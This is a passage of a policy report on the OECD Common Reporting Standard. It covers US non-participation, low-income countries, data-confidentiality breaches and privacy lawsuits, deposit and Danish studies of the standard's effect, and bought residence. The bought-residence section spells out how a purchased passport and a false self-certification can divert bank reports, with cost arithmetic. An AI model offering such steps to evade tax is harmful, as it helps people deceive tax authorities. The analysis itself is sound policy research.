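Of the OECD's 38 members, only the United States doesn't exchange data under the CRS. The OECD's monitoring report mentions it in a note that gives the official American position. The United States has exchanged data under its FATCA agreements since 2015, and in some of them it has committed to working towards equal reciprocity.

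This reply is weaker because Congress has not passed the legislation that equal reciprocity requires. The United States reports interest on individuals' accounts to some partners, but nothing about the people who control a company. If a German woman holds a Miami account through a Delaware company, the FATCA agreement is therefore unlikely to reveal her ownership to Germany. If the same company held the money in Singapore, the bank there would have to look for the company's owner.

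The CRS requires banks to identify the people who control professionally managed funds from non-participating countries. However, this rule binds only banks in participating countries, so it has no effect on a Delaware fund that keeps its money in Miami.

In *Developing countries' access to CbCR*, a 2017 article for the Tax Justice Network, Cobham called the United States "Tax Haven USA" and predicted, correctly so far, that it wouldn't join the CRS. The label seems fair for accounts held through companies, but less so for ordinary savings accounts, which the United States partly reports. Whether many evaders have used this gap depends on where their deposits went.

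The United States also has little to gain by joining. Because of FATCA's 30% tax, it already has something close to an arrangement the MCAA doesn't allow, in which a country receives full data in return for partial data. The Global Forum can press Jordan and Montenegro to set a date, but nobody has found a way to put similar pressure on the United States. A scheme for reporting compute would suffer even more if the United States stayed out, because the largest cloud companies are American.

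### Low-income countries

The other large gap is among the poorest countries. By late 2025, all but one of the OECD's members were exchanging data. Of the roughly 25 countries the World Bank classed as low-income that year, only Rwanda and Uganda were exchanging data, and both had just started. Adoption is higher among middle-income countries. Eighteen developing countries, including Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, had volunteered to start in 2025 or earlier, although the Global Forum had not originally asked them to commit to a date. All of them except Morocco and Senegal had begun.

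The OECD presents the arrangement as considerate of poorer countries. Those without a financial centre can join when they choose, and the Global Forum helps them prepare. It gave technical assistance to over 110 jurisdictions in 2025, and more than 20,000 tax officials received training, according to the OECD's *Global Forum’s tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025* (2026).

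Developing countries that do take part receive much more data than they send. Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries’ Tax Info Requests* (2026) reports that in 2024 they sent data on 21 million accounts worth €440 billion and received data on 53 million accounts worth €2.7 trillion. None of the countries in those figures was low-income under the World Bank's classification, because Rwanda and Uganda started only in 2025.

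Critics argue that the conditions for joining keep poor countries out. Cobham made a related argument about country-by-country reports, in which multinationals tell tax authorities their profits and taxes in each country. Countries exchange these reports under a similar multilateral agreement, which only 53 of nearly 200 jurisdictions had signed by May 2017. He pointed out that even signatories depended on others to activate an exchange relationship with them.

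Reciprocity is a burden for a country like Malawi. To learn about its residents' accounts in Zurich, Malawi would have to pass a reporting law, supervise its own banks and build a system for sending data about the few foreigners who save there. It would also have to show that it can protect the data it receives, and then persuade Switzerland to list it as an exchange partner. The confidentiality condition is reasonable, since a leaked list of rich people's accounts could put them in danger, but the duty to send data is harder to justify when Malawi has so little to send.

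Defenders of the requirement to send information can answer that an exempt country might attract the money that others are trying to find. Morocco had been free to choose its own date for starting exchanges until the Global Forum identified it as a jurisdiction of relevance in 2025, so the Forum clearly thinks a country's importance can change. This supports reviewing exemptions regularly, but it gives little reason to refuse one to a country with hardly any foreign depositors.

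It is hard to tell how many countries stay out because of the conditions and how many because their governments don't want the data. Some governments may not want it because politicians have accounts abroad themselves. A temporary right to receive data without sending any would help separate the two groups, because a government that turned it down could no longer blame the cost. However, adding that right to the MCAA would require written consent from every authority that has the agreement in effect, so a single financial centre could block it.

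## Confidentiality checks and privacy challenges, 2014 to 2026

A country that adopts the CRS has to send data to its partners, but it can't expect to receive theirs until it has shown that it can keep the data secret. A fraudster or kidnapper who got hold of a bank's report on the Munich customer would learn where she lives, when she was born and how much money she has.

The Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters allows the receiving country to show the data only to people who deal with tax, such as tax officials and courts. To use the data for anything else, such as investigating bribery, the receiving country generally needs permission from the country that sent it.

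### The Global Forum's assessment

Before a country first receives data, experts from other governments assess it for the Global Forum. They first check whether its law keeps the data confidential, so that a freedom-of-information request, for example, can't force the tax office to publish a list of foreign accounts. They then check the tax office's information security, including whether it vets its staff, limits and records who opens the files, and cancels departing employees' passwords. They also check whether an official who sells a file would face a real penalty and whether the tax office has a plan for containing a leak.

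The Forum assesses the country again after it starts receiving data, when the experts can see how its staff handle the files. According to the OECD, a country with substantive weaknesses must fix them before it can start or continue receiving data.

Partners can also act on their own. The MCAA requires a country to notify the OECD's secretariat immediately of any breach of confidentiality, and the secretariat informs the country's partners. A partner that considers the failure serious can suspend exchange with immediate effect. (Governments that exchanged reports on compute would probably want similar checks, because the reports could reveal cloud customers' trade secrets.)

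The assessment is mainly about whether a tax office can keep a secret. A repressive government with a well-run tax office could pass it.

### Bulgaria and Curaçao

In July 2019 a hacker emailed Bulgarian journalists files from the National Revenue Agency, the country's tax office. The files covered about 6 million people, roughly a third of them dead, in a country of 7 million. They contained names, national identity numbers, addresses and incomes. Most of this was ordinary domestic tax data, but other countries had reportedly sent some of it under automatic exchange.

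Partners stopped sending data to Bulgaria while it repaired its security, so Bulgaria lost information about its residents' foreign accounts. Bulgaria still sent data to 65 partners in 2019 and 71 in 2020, according to the OECD, so the suspension did not deprive them of information.

The Bulgarian data protection authority fined the agency about €2.6 million, and many people sued it for damages. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in one of these cases that fear of misuse can itself count as damage, and that the agency had to prove its security had been appropriate. The ruling gives victims a remedy, though it can't make the data secret again. The breach also suggests that the Forum's first assessment offers limited assurance, since Bulgaria must have passed it to receive data.

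In a more unusual case, Curaçao suspended its own exchanges in 2025 to review its safeguards. The OECD calls the suspension temporary and doesn't mention a theft. As a result, the 78 partners that had received data from Curaçao in 2024 stopped receiving information about their residents' accounts there.

Curaçao's banks still have to report, and in March 2026 the Ministry of Finance reminded them in its *Notice to Financial Institutions* (2026) to file their data for 2025 by the end of that month. The tax authority was still collecting foreigners' account details before anyone had announced that its safeguards were adequate. Stopping the exchange does little to protect the data in the authority's own files, though it does protect data in transit and abroad.

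### The case against bulk exchange

Critics of the CRS object to the bulk exchange of data as well as to weak security. The police normally need a reason to look into someone's bank account, but under the CRS, tax authorities exchange data on millions of accounts without having to suspect any of the owners. A bank reports a nurse's savings account along with a millionaire's portfolio. Tax offices in two countries then keep copies, which hackers could steal, and the CRS sets no common date for deleting them.

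Some participating governments, including those of China, Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan, have imprisoned critics. Suppose an opposition politician in such a country secretly keeps money in Zurich to support an independent newspaper and to live on if she has to flee. If her country is one of Switzerland's partners, her government learns through the CRS how much she has and where it is. It can then charge her with tax evasion, which she may have committed.

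Defenders of the CRS reply that the reports contain little beyond what a tax office needs to check a tax return. They don't list individual payments, for example, so the politician's government wouldn't learn from them that she was paying a newspaper.

They can also point to domestic reporting. A resident of France has to declare her foreign interest anyway, and a bank in Lyon would report the interest it paid her without suspecting her of anything, so it is hard to see why a bank in Zurich should owe her more secrecy. This argument works well for France and Denmark but less well for Germany, where banks generally deduct a flat 25% tax from a resident's interest and don't routinely tell the tax office her balance. The CRS therefore gives German officials more information about the Munich customer's account in Singapore than they normally get about her account in Munich.

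The strongest reply is that if banks reported only suspicious customers, someone would first have to identify those customers, and this requirement was the weakness of exchange on request.

None of this helps the politician. A government can protect her by refusing to list her country as a partner, but it then also stops reporting that country's tax evaders, who may include the officials persecuting her.

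### What courts have accepted

Courts have generally accepted that governments may send account data abroad for tax purposes. The best-known judgment, *G.S.B. v Switzerland*, predates the first CRS exchanges. In 2009 Switzerland agreed to process an American request for details of about 4,450 accounts at UBS, its largest bank. A Swiss court held that the government couldn't do this without parliament's approval, which parliament gave in 2010. One customer, G.S.B., complained to the European Court of Human Rights that sending his details to the IRS violated his right to private life.

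Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a government to interfere with private life if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary for a legitimate aim, such as the country's economic well-being. In December 2015 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation in G.S.B.'s case. The court accepted that Switzerland had good reason to settle a dispute that threatened its banks. It gave Switzerland wide discretion because the data was purely financial and not intimate. G.S.B. had also been able to contest the transfer in the Swiss courts.

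The judgment is final, but it gives the CRS only limited support. The American request covered accounts that met criteria pointing to tax fraud, and a court heard G.S.B.'s case before the transfer. Under the CRS, banks report customers without any requirement that someone suspect them first, and the customers get no such hearing.

In July 2019, France's highest administrative court rejected a challenge to automatic transfers under FATCA. An association of "accidental Americans" had brought the case. These are American citizens, usually by birth in the United States, who have few other ties to the country.

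A recent English case suggests that it is also difficult to stop a transfer by challenging the recipient's motives. A wealthy man named Kadas argued that HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, should not have assumed that Spanish officials were acting in good faith. According to 11KBW's *Rupert Paines and Rita Dias successful in data transfer JR*, the High Court dismissed his claim in December 2025. The politician might do better, because that transfer took place under an ordinary tax treaty rather than the CRS and Spain is not a dictatorship, but she would first have to find out that a transfer was coming.

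### Public registers of company owners

The EU Court of Justice was stricter when governments made information about wealth public. A 2018 directive against money laundering required member states to let anyone look up who ultimately owned a company. Two applicants asked Luxembourg's register to restrict access to their information, and one argued that publicity put him and his family at risk of crimes such as kidnapping.

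The court applied the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life and personal data and allows governments to limit these rights only as far as necessary. In November 2022 it struck down the provision on public access. The court accepted that fighting money laundering was a legitimate aim, but found that opening the register to everyone was not strictly necessary to achieve it. The ruling left the registers in place, and officials kept their access. In 2024 the EU replaced open access with access for people who can show a legitimate interest, including journalists.

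The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *FATCA* (2025) cites the judgment alongside the firm's own case against FATCA. The court objected to giving information to strangers. This weakens the comparison, because under the CRS tax authorities exchange data in confidence, and the recipient is an authority to which the taxpayer owes a truthful declaration. The European Court of Human Rights also objected to publicity in 2023, when it ruled against Hungary for publishing the names and home addresses of people who owed tax.

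### The Belgian decisions on FATCA

The most serious legal threat to bulk exchange is a Belgian complaint under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A Belgian-American dual citizen and an association of accidental Americans objected to the Belgian finance ministry sending their bank data to the IRS.

In May 2023 the Belgian Data Protection Authority found the FATCA transfers unlawful and prohibited them, according to its *FATCA* (2025). The Market Court in Brussels annulled that decision that December because the authority had not given enough reasons, as Slaughter and May's *International transfers in the limelight again with Belgian decision on FATCA* explains. In April 2025 a differently composed panel of the authority again found the transfers unlawful. This time it gave the ministry a year to comply, according to The Brussels Times' *Sharing tax records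 with US*.

The ministry's main defence was Article 96 of the GDPR, which keeps older international agreements in force if they complied with the EU law that applied before 24 May 2016. Belgium had signed its FATCA agreement in April 2014, but the authority found that the agreement had violated the earlier law too. Mishcon de Reya's *Unofficial Summary of Decision*, written by lawyers campaigning against FATCA, sets out the authority's reasons.

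The first was proportionality. The agreement covers Americans in Belgium even when nothing suggests that they evade tax. Many owe no US tax, since Americans abroad can exclude up to $130,000 of earned income for 2025. The agreement also lets banks choose whether to report accounts below $50,000, so the authority reasoned that reporting them can't be necessary.

The authority also found that the agreement lacked safeguards. It sets no limit on how long the IRS may keep the data and provides no right to see or correct it, no effective remedy and no independent supervision. The authority considered the stated purpose, improving tax compliance, too vague.

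The points about safeguards are persuasive, and governments could fix most of the problems by amending the agreement. The objection to reporting without suspicion is too broad, because it would also apply to the domestic reporting that keeps Danish evasion so low. The authority relied partly on a 2022 judgment of the EU Court of Justice, which it read as forbidding generalised data collection by tax offices. In that case, a Latvian tax office had asked a website for details of people advertising cars. The court allowed such requests as long as the tax office asked only for the data it needed, and for no longer a period than it needed.

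### Thirteen questions for the EU Court of Justice

The finance ministry appealed again, and in December 2025 the Brussels court sent 13 questions to the EU Court of Justice. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-804/25, Autorité de protection des données* (2026) lists them. They include the following:

- whether a country may send data on all American nationals without first selecting accounts that pose a risk of evasion;
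- whether the agreement needed a time limit on keeping the data;
- whether a notice from the bank is enough to inform customers, or the tax authority must tell them itself;
- which safeguards the agreement must spell out before data can leave the EU;
- whether it matters that the United States sends less data than it receives.

The Court of Justice had published no judgment by October 2026. A ruling against the transfers could force EU governments to renegotiate their agreements with the United States, according to Mondaq's *EU Court Of Justice To Examine GDPR Compliance Of FATCA-Related Bank Data*. If the agreements lapsed instead, European banks would be directly subject to FATCA, including its 30% tax, while privacy law might still stop them from reporting.

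The case concerns FATCA, but much of the reasoning could apply to the CRS. Some of the objections would be weaker against the CRS, and one would be stronger.

| Objection to FATCA transfers | How far it applies to the CRS |
|---|---|
| Many people in the reports owe no tax to the country that receives them | Less, because banks report people to the country where they are tax resident |
| Banks may report small accounts | More, because banks must report individuals' accounts of any size |
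| The agreement has no time limit on keeping data | Similar outside the EU; EU law limits retention to what is necessary |
| Customers may not know about the transfer | Less for customers of EU banks, which must tell them before reporting |
| The data leaves the EU | Not at all between member states; fully for countries such as China, whose data protection the EU has not recognised as adequate |

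A judgment based on citizenship would therefore leave the CRS mostly intact, but one that required suspicion before any bulk transfer would threaten the whole arrangement, probably including exchange inside the EU. The court seems unlikely to require suspicion, given its approach in the Latvian case. It might well demand time limits, clearer notice and better safeguards for data that leaves the EU.

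### The British challenge

Jennifer Webster grew up in the United States, moved to Britain in 2000 and gave up her American citizenship in 2019, according to Legal Futures' *Claimant “does not know” identity of funder backing her case*. HMRC sent her account data to the IRS between 2016 and 2020. In October 2021 she sued, arguing that the transfers were disproportionate and that her data had less protection in America than in Britain.

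Milford, Paines and Taunton (2024), the barristers who represent HMRC, note that Webster's claim could also affect the CRS. Webster capped her damages at £50,000, but her legal costs are many times higher. An anonymous funder is paying them, and HMRC obtained an order requiring disclosure of the funder's name. HMRC also argued that a challenge of this scale should have gone through judicial review, the procedure for contesting government decisions, and that bringing it as an ordinary damages claim was an abuse of process.

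Webster refused to comply and instead asked the High Court to throw out HMRC's abuse argument. The court rejected her request in March 2024. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FATCA under attack*, the funder is a group of companies belonging to an international business whose owners are not subject to FATCA, but its name remained secret. Katten's *Tax transparency and data privacy* points out that the judgment dealt with procedure and did not decide whether the transfers are lawful.

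Webster has also complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, which had earlier sided with HMRC. In June 2026, Mishcon de Reya's *Threat of judicial review leads ICO to withdraw decision on FATCA complaint* reported that the regulator had withdrawn its latest refusal to investigate and would give the complaint to a different decision-maker. The firm, which represents Webster, calls this a remarkable success but concedes that it may be temporary. Nearly five years after she sued, no British court had decided whether the transfers were lawful.

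### Changing the law instead

Some EU governments would rather amend the GDPR than wait for the courts to rule. Exceptions in its Article 49 let data leave the EU without the usual safeguards. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, reads these exceptions narrowly. In April 2026 Spain circulated a paper proposing to extend them to transfers, including large-scale and systematic ones, under international tax cooperation agreements. El Periódico's *España propone reformar la ley europea de privacidad para facilitar la transferencia* (2026) reports that a compromise text among the governments dropped the term "large-scale" but kept much of the proposal. A critic from European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told the newspaper that an exception meant for limited situations would become the basis for routine transfers.

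*Spanien vill luckra upp GDPR* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Spain and several other countries were still pressing for more flexibility in early October. On 21 October the governments agreed their position on the wider package of amendments, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Five days later the leader of a group of accidental Americans asked the Board to confirm that its limits on systematic transfers still applied to tax data. *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps* (Pinner, 2026) reports that wording in the draft law could suggest otherwise.

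The governments still have to negotiate the package with the European Parliament. Even if the Parliament accepts the wording, the transfers could be challenged, because the Charter ranks above the GDPR and the Court of Justice can strike down an amendment it finds disproportionate, as it did with the public registers.

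## Offshore deposits after the first exchanges, 2017 to 2026

Tax authorities exchanged the first CRS reports in September 2017, and Switzerland, Singapore and Hong Kong joined in 2018. Most economists who studied the effect compared total deposits in tax havens before and after exchange began, and found falls of roughly 10 to 20%. A team in Denmark instead used banks' reports on individual Danes, and concluded that the exchange had closed about 70% of the "offshore tax gap", the tax that people owe on wealth abroad but don't pay. The tax gap can shrink by more than deposits do because someone who starts declaring a foreign account can leave the money where it is.

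### Deposits by country pair

The deposit studies use the same quarterly statistics from the Bank for International Settlements as the research on the 2009 treaties. O’Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer (2019), in *Exchange of Information and Bank Deposits in International Financial Centres*, a working paper for the OECD, set out the usual method. In its general form, the equation is:

log D(i,j,q) = α + β·E(i,j,q) + μ(i,j) + λ(q) + ε(i,j,q)

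D is the amount that residents of country j hold in haven i at the end of quarter q. E is 0 before the two countries begin automatic exchange and 1 afterwards. μ accounts for lasting differences between pairs of countries, such as the French keeping more money in Switzerland than Australians do. λ accounts for anything that affects all pairs in the same quarter, such as a fall in interest rates. α is a constant, β measures the effect of automatic exchange, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained.

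Because deposits are measured in logarithms, the percentage change is 100 × (e^β − 1). If β is −0.25, e^β is about 0.78, so deposits fall by about 22%. If French residents held $100 million in Jersey, their deposits would fall to about $78 million.

The method works best when pairs start exchanging at different times, because the late starters then serve as a comparison for what would have happened without exchange. Most pairs started in 2017 or 2018, so a fall caused by the CRS is hard to tell apart from a general decline in offshore banking, and λ may absorb part of the effect.

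### The estimates

O'Reilly and colleagues studied 16 financial centres from 2006 to 2018. Their main estimate is that deposits fell by 22% once automatic exchange began, or by about 17% when they also accounted for FATCA. The journal version, O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer (2021), also gives 22%. Some versions of the analysis without λ give falls of 28 to 31%.

The other well-known estimate is about half as large. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, found that the CRS reduced deposits in havens by 11.5%. The estimate in their 2018 version was 11.9%. According to the Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion by individuals*, they used deposits in non-haven countries as the comparison group because the CRS gave tax evaders no reason to move money out of those countries.

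O'Reilly and colleagues also describe two other studies. Menkhoff and Miethe (2019) followed eight centres from 2003 to 2017 and found that deposits fell significantly when automatic exchange agreements took effect, while the effect of new agreements to exchange information on request had faded over time. Beer, Coelho and Leduc, at the International Monetary Fund, covered 17 centres from 1995 to mid-2018 and also found lower deposits after automatic exchange.

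The studies' different end dates probably explain much of the gap between 11.5% and 22%. Casi and colleagues' data end in the month of the first exchanges, so they mostly measure how depositors reacted when banks began collecting information. O'Reilly and colleagues had only five more quarters of data.

An average across havens also depends a good deal on which ones it includes. The 2018 version of Casi and colleagues' paper covered only Guernsey, Jersey, the Isle of Man, Hong Kong and Macao. Between 2008 and 2019, deposits fell in the first three but rose in Hong Kong and Macao, as they did in Singapore.

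The OECD paper also records exchange incorrectly. It counts two countries as exchanging once both have started exchanging with any country, although many such pairs don't exchange with each other. The economist Robert McCauley raised this at a workshop in December 2019, in his slides on the paper, *Exchange of information and bank deposits in international financial centres* (McCauley, 2019), and asked whether it biases the estimates towards zero. It probably does, since pairs that weren't exchanging under the CRS would dilute the average effect for pairs that were.

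### Did the money go to the United States?

Casi and colleagues found that the United States had become an attractive place for cross-border deposits. This change came when banks elsewhere began to collect data for the CRS, which is consistent with the CRS having contributed to it. In the 2018 version of the paper, they more cautiously called the country "potentially attractive".

The incentive is clear, especially for an owner who uses a Delaware company. But the statistics show only which country a deposit nominally came from, and people have many reasons to hold dollars in America. McCauley mentions a change in American deposit insurance that cost banks about 0.1% of the deposits affected and moved half a trillion dollars out of offshore accounts. That is more than the $410 billion by which deposits fell between 2008 and early 2019 in the OECD paper's main group of havens. The insurance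 change came too early to explain what Casi and colleagues found, but it shows how easily ordinary business could obscure the effects of tax evasion in the data. Some hidden money has very likely gone to the United States, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### What deposits leave out

Like the study of the 2009 treaties, these studies leave out shares and bonds and assign each account to its nominal owner. Leaving out shares and bonds creates a large gap, since deposits made up only 13.5% of what Italians disclosed when they came forward under a disclosure programme, according to a study that O'Reilly and colleagues cite.

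The figures also include deposits held by companies, investment funds and governments. If tax evaders held half of the total, as the treaty study assumed, and nobody else reacted, a 22% fall would mean that evaders had withdrawn 44% of their deposits.

A more basic problem is that a fall in deposits isn't the same as a fall in evasion. McCauley asked whether it was necessary or sufficient for better compliance, and it must be neither. If the Munich customer begins to declare her Singapore account and leaves the money there, Germany collects its tax and the statistics don't change. If she moves the money to Miami under a company's name, deposits in Singapore fall but Germany collects nothing. Deposits would fall by the same amount if she spent the money.

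### Following individual Danes

To find out what owners did, researchers need the same people's bank reports, transfers and tax returns. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, latest version September 2026) uses such data, which the Danish tax authority provided. The data include every CRS and FATCA report that Denmark received for 2016 to 2019 (about 650,000 a year), the whole population's tax and wealth records, and transfers between Danish banks and accounts abroad since 2005.

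For 2019, foreign banks reported 98.8 billion kroner of Danish household wealth under the CRS (at a little over six kroner to the dollar), or 4.3% of GDP. The richest 0.01% of households owned about half of what Danes held directly in havens. About 46% of the reported wealth was in the accounts of holding companies, which belonged to only about 1,400 people. Foreign banks had therefore identified the owners of many of these companies, which they had not done under the Savings Directive.

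Boas and colleagues compared transfers that people in Denmark received from their own accounts in havens with transfers they received from accounts held there by others, such as wages or refunds. The second kind had no reason to change because of the CRS. The two moved together from 2005 to 2012. They separated in 2013, when the G20 endorsed automatic exchange, and transfers from people's own accounts eventually rose by 150% relative to the others. More than half of the increase came from the richest 0.1%.

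The money that people brought home to Denmark seems to have been hidden before. For every krone they brought home, their reported wealth in Denmark rose by a krone, but their reported foreign wealth didn't fall. It should have fallen if they had been declaring the foreign account. Three years later, every 100 kroner brought home was producing about 2.2 kroner a year in extra tax.

In total, Danes brought home an estimated 13.2 billion kroner because of the CRS, with a margin of error from 9.6 to 16.8 billion. Leaving out people who had used a Danish tax amnesty barely changed the estimate. The effect of other events that frightened owners of hidden accounts in 2013 is harder to rule out. That August, the United States began a programme under which Swiss banks had to disclose suspected tax offences involving American clients, and this might well have prompted Danes with secret Swiss accounts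 to bring their money home too.

The number of Danes declaring foreign interest or dividends rose from about 15,000 in 2015 to almost 50,000 in 2020. Boas and colleagues attribute about 30,000 of these declarers to the CRS, after allowing for the earlier upward trend. The timing supports this, because declarations jumped in 2016 among people with accounts in countries that first reported for that year, and in 2017 among those with accounts in countries that started a year later.

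Most of the newcomers had small accounts. Their extra income came to 63 million kroner a year, which the researchers converted to 6 billion kroner of wealth using average rates of return. They found no clear break among people declaring more than 100,000 kroner of foreign income, and assumed that the CRS had no effect on this group. This assumption may be too cautious, because the group's declarations had begun to rise in 2014.

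Auditors can now find people who didn't declare income that a bank had reported. The researchers identified 3,655 taxpayers who had declared at least 5,000 kroner less in foreign interest and dividends than their banks had reported. Danish officials set out to audit the 100 with the largest gaps and a random sample of the rest, and completed 543 audits.

About 78% of the 3,655 owed tax, but only 45% of the top 100 did. The largest gaps were often mistakes, such as a bank reporting the wrong amount or currency, or a taxpayer putting the income in the wrong box. Scaled up, the audits suggest that Danes failed to declare at least 16% of the foreign interest and dividends that banks reported. The Danish experiment of Kleven and colleagues had found that less than 1% of domestic income reported by third parties went undeclared. Reports from foreign banks are much less effective than reports from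 domestic ones, though 2019 was early and people may have become more careful since.

### The reports that never came

Boas and colleagues also used bank transfers to test whether foreign banks were reporting. If a Dane transferred money to or from her own account in Singapore in both 2019 and 2020, she must have had the account at the end of 2019, so Denmark should have a report on it. They found 20,383 people who had made such transfers to or from a foreign account. Danish officials could match only 48% of them to a report.

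Some of the missing reports had probably arrived, but officials could not match them to a specific taxpayer. They matched only 68% of all reports on individuals for that year. If every bank had reported, about 68% of these people should therefore have had a match. Only 48% did, which is 20 points, or about 30%, lower. No report seems to have arrived for roughly 30% of these people.

| Tax year | People matched to a report | All reports matched to a person | Implied share of people with no report |
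|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 12% | 66% | 81% |
| 2017 | 37% | 60% | 39% |
| 2018 | 44% | 60% | 26% |
| 2019 | 48% | 68% | 30% |

The missing accounts were smaller than average, so they held only about 17% of the group's foreign wealth, based on estimated balances. Havens did about as well as other OECD countries, and countries that were neither OECD members nor havens did worst. Banks did better in countries where they already sent their own government the figures used to fill in residents' tax returns.

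The 30% isn't a pure measure of cheating by banks. A customer may have moved to Denmark without telling the bank, or used a residence permit bought elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that reports on these people are as easy to match as other reports. And a careful evader wouldn't send money through a Danish bank twice in his own name, so the worst cases may not be in the sample at all. (A system for reporting compute would need some independent record like these transfers, perhaps chip sales, to discover which cloud companies were leaving customers out.)

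### From three responses to 70%

The headline figure compares these responses with the wealth that Danes would have hidden in foreign accounts if the CRS had never existed. The figure covers only accounts in people's own names.

| | Billion kroner | Share of hidden wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth in foreign banks' reports | 53.1 | |
| Wealth the banks failed to report | 11.1 | |
| Wealth brought home because of the CRS | 13.2 | |
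| Total abroad without the CRS | 77.5 | |
| Of this, declared even without the CRS | 47.4 | |
| Hidden without the CRS | 30.1 | 100% |
| Brought home | 13.2 | 44% |
| Newly declared | 6.0 | 20% |
| Detectable by audit | 3.6 | 12% |
| Still hidden | 7.3 | 24% |

The three responses add up to 76%. But auditors had dealt with only 1 billion of the 3.6 billion kroner they could now detect. Counting just that billion gives 67%, and "about 70%" is a fair description of the two figures together. The 2026 version keeps the estimate from an earlier version with the same title, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024), but its introduction is more restrained than the earlier one, which called automatic exchange "a game changer".

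Boas and colleagues give a range of 56 to 95%, which allows for statistical error in the three responses but treats the 30.1 billion kroner of hidden wealth as known. That figure is also uncertain, because the 47.4 billion that people would have declared anyway has a margin of error from 23.3 to 71.5 billion. At the low end, Danes would have hidden about 54 billion, and the CRS would have dealt with only 42% of it. The high end can't be right, because Danes would then have hidden 6 billion, which is less than they brought home.

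A separate estimate of 27.2 billion kroner for 2019 offers some reassurance, since it is close to 30.1 billion. It is based on an older figure for Danes' hidden wealth in 2007 and on the assumption that this wealth would have grown with the economy. It also rests on its own rough assumption that people held half of the money in their own names.

The calculation also leaves out wealth that people moved outside the CRS in response to it, for example from a Swiss bank to an American one or into a villa in Spain. If Danes had moved another 10 billion kroner in this way, the closed share would drop from 76% to 57%.

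Holding companies' accounts make up nearly half of the reported wealth. Transfers to Danes from haven accounts belonging to entities or people in other havens, mostly shell companies, rose by about 500% relative to the comparison group, so some of these owners certainly reacted. The evidence on the rest is thin. It comes from audits of 26 companies, which officials picked from 4,619 because they looked suspicious. Extrapolating from these audits suggests that companies still hide 2 to 5 billion kroner, but that estimate excludes accounts whose Danish owner the bank never identified. The 70% figure therefore covers only the accounts not held through holding companies, which are better measured.

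Even on cautious assumptions, the policy appears to bring Denmark far more money than it costs. Boas and colleagues estimate that it raises about 358 million kroner a year in extra tax, counting no benefit from holding companies, and costs the tax authority and banks 47 million a year. They also estimate that the CRS brought at least ten times as much offshore income into compliance as the Savings Directive had.

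### Has evasion fallen by two-thirds worldwide?

The EU Tax Observatory puts untaxed wealth in havens at 9% of world GDP until 2015 and 3 to 4% since. These figures imply that offshore evasion worldwide has fallen by roughly 55 to 65%, which people often round to two-thirds. The Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026), a review of the first ten years of the CRS, also concludes that the standard has significantly reduced the scope for evasion.

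The Danish result is close to the global one but doesn't independently support it, because researchers from the Observatory carried out the Danish work. Generalising from Denmark is also hard. Boas and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other countries with well-funded tax authorities, since the same banks send reports in the same format to more than 100 governments. They mention newer studies of France, Colombia and South Africa that also find large improvements. However, account owners have less reason to fear detection where officials rarely open the files, and the CRS adds no risk of detection for residents of countries outside it.

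The deposit studies are consistent with a two-thirds fall in evasion, even though a 22% fall in deposits is much smaller. In Denmark, people brought home only about a third of the wealth they held directly in havens. Much of the remaining improvement came from people who kept their accounts abroad but began to pay tax on them. If the same happened elsewhere, deposits would fall moderately and evasion would fall much more. But the deposit figures would also look like this if most of the missing money had been hidden somewhere else, so they can't confirm the global estimate.

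A fall of well over half is believable for Denmark and probably for similar countries. Worldwide, two-thirds is a reasonable guess, but the true figure could easily be less than half.

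## Avoiding a report through bought residence or other assets, 2018 to 2026

Some of the money that left haven banks after 2014 may have gone where the CRS doesn't apply. The owner of a hidden account in Zurich can tell the bank she lives in a country other than her own, or close the account and buy something banks don't report, such as a flat in London. People did both before the CRS, but it gave them more reason to by making a simple secret account riskier.

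### Bought residence and passports

Dozens of countries sell residence permits or citizenship. The buyer makes a donation, buys a house or invests in a local business, and in many programmes she never has to live there. Most buyers probably want to travel without visas, or to have somewhere to go if life at home becomes dangerous. But the documents can also mislead a bank about where the buyer lives.

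*The new luxury freeports*, a page on the EU Tax Observatory's website, gives the example of a German resident who donates $100,000 to a government agency in Dominica and receives a passport, with no duty to live there. She uses the passport to open a Swiss bank account. If she signs a self-certification that she is resident in Dominica, and the bank has no German address or telephone number for her, the bank will report her as a resident of Dominica. Germany, where she still lives and owes tax, gets no report. If she had chosen a country without an income tax, there might be no report at all, because such a country can decline to receive CRS data.

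A passport doesn't change where someone is resident for tax, so her statement to the bank is false and this isn't strictly a loophole. The passport she bought for $100,000 makes the false statement easier to believe. If she really settled in Dominica, the report would go to the right place.

At that price the method only makes sense for rich people. Suppose her hidden money earns 4% a year, she owes 25% tax on the income, and the penalty equals the tax. If the bank's report goes to Germany and gives her a 60% chance of being caught, hiding the income costs more on average than declaring it. If the passport lowers that chance to 5%, hiding the income costs on average only a tenth of the tax. With $10 million abroad, she then saves $90,000 a year and recovers the price of the passport in about 13 months. With $500,000, she saves $4,500 a year and needs 22 years to recover it.

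Langenmayr and Zyska (2021), in *Escaping the Exchange of Information*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model in which people with high incomes buy a second citizenship to lower the probability that information exchange exposes them. They also look for signs of this in data on cross-border bank deposits. People who use a bought passport at a bank will tend to give the country that sold it as their home, so banks in havens should record more deposits from a country once it starts selling citizenship. Haven deposits from these countries increased after the programmes started, and the journal version, *Escaping the exchange of information* (2023), has the same result.

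Langenmayr and Zyska call this indirect evidence, which seems right. Some buyers do move, and legally bring their foreign accounts with them. The programmes also bring in donations and property investment, and the local agencies and developers that receive the money may keep some of it abroad. Still, the result fits Ahrens and colleagues' finding that investment in the eurozone from secretive countries grew only where those countries also sold residence rights or passports.

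### The OECD's list and its questions

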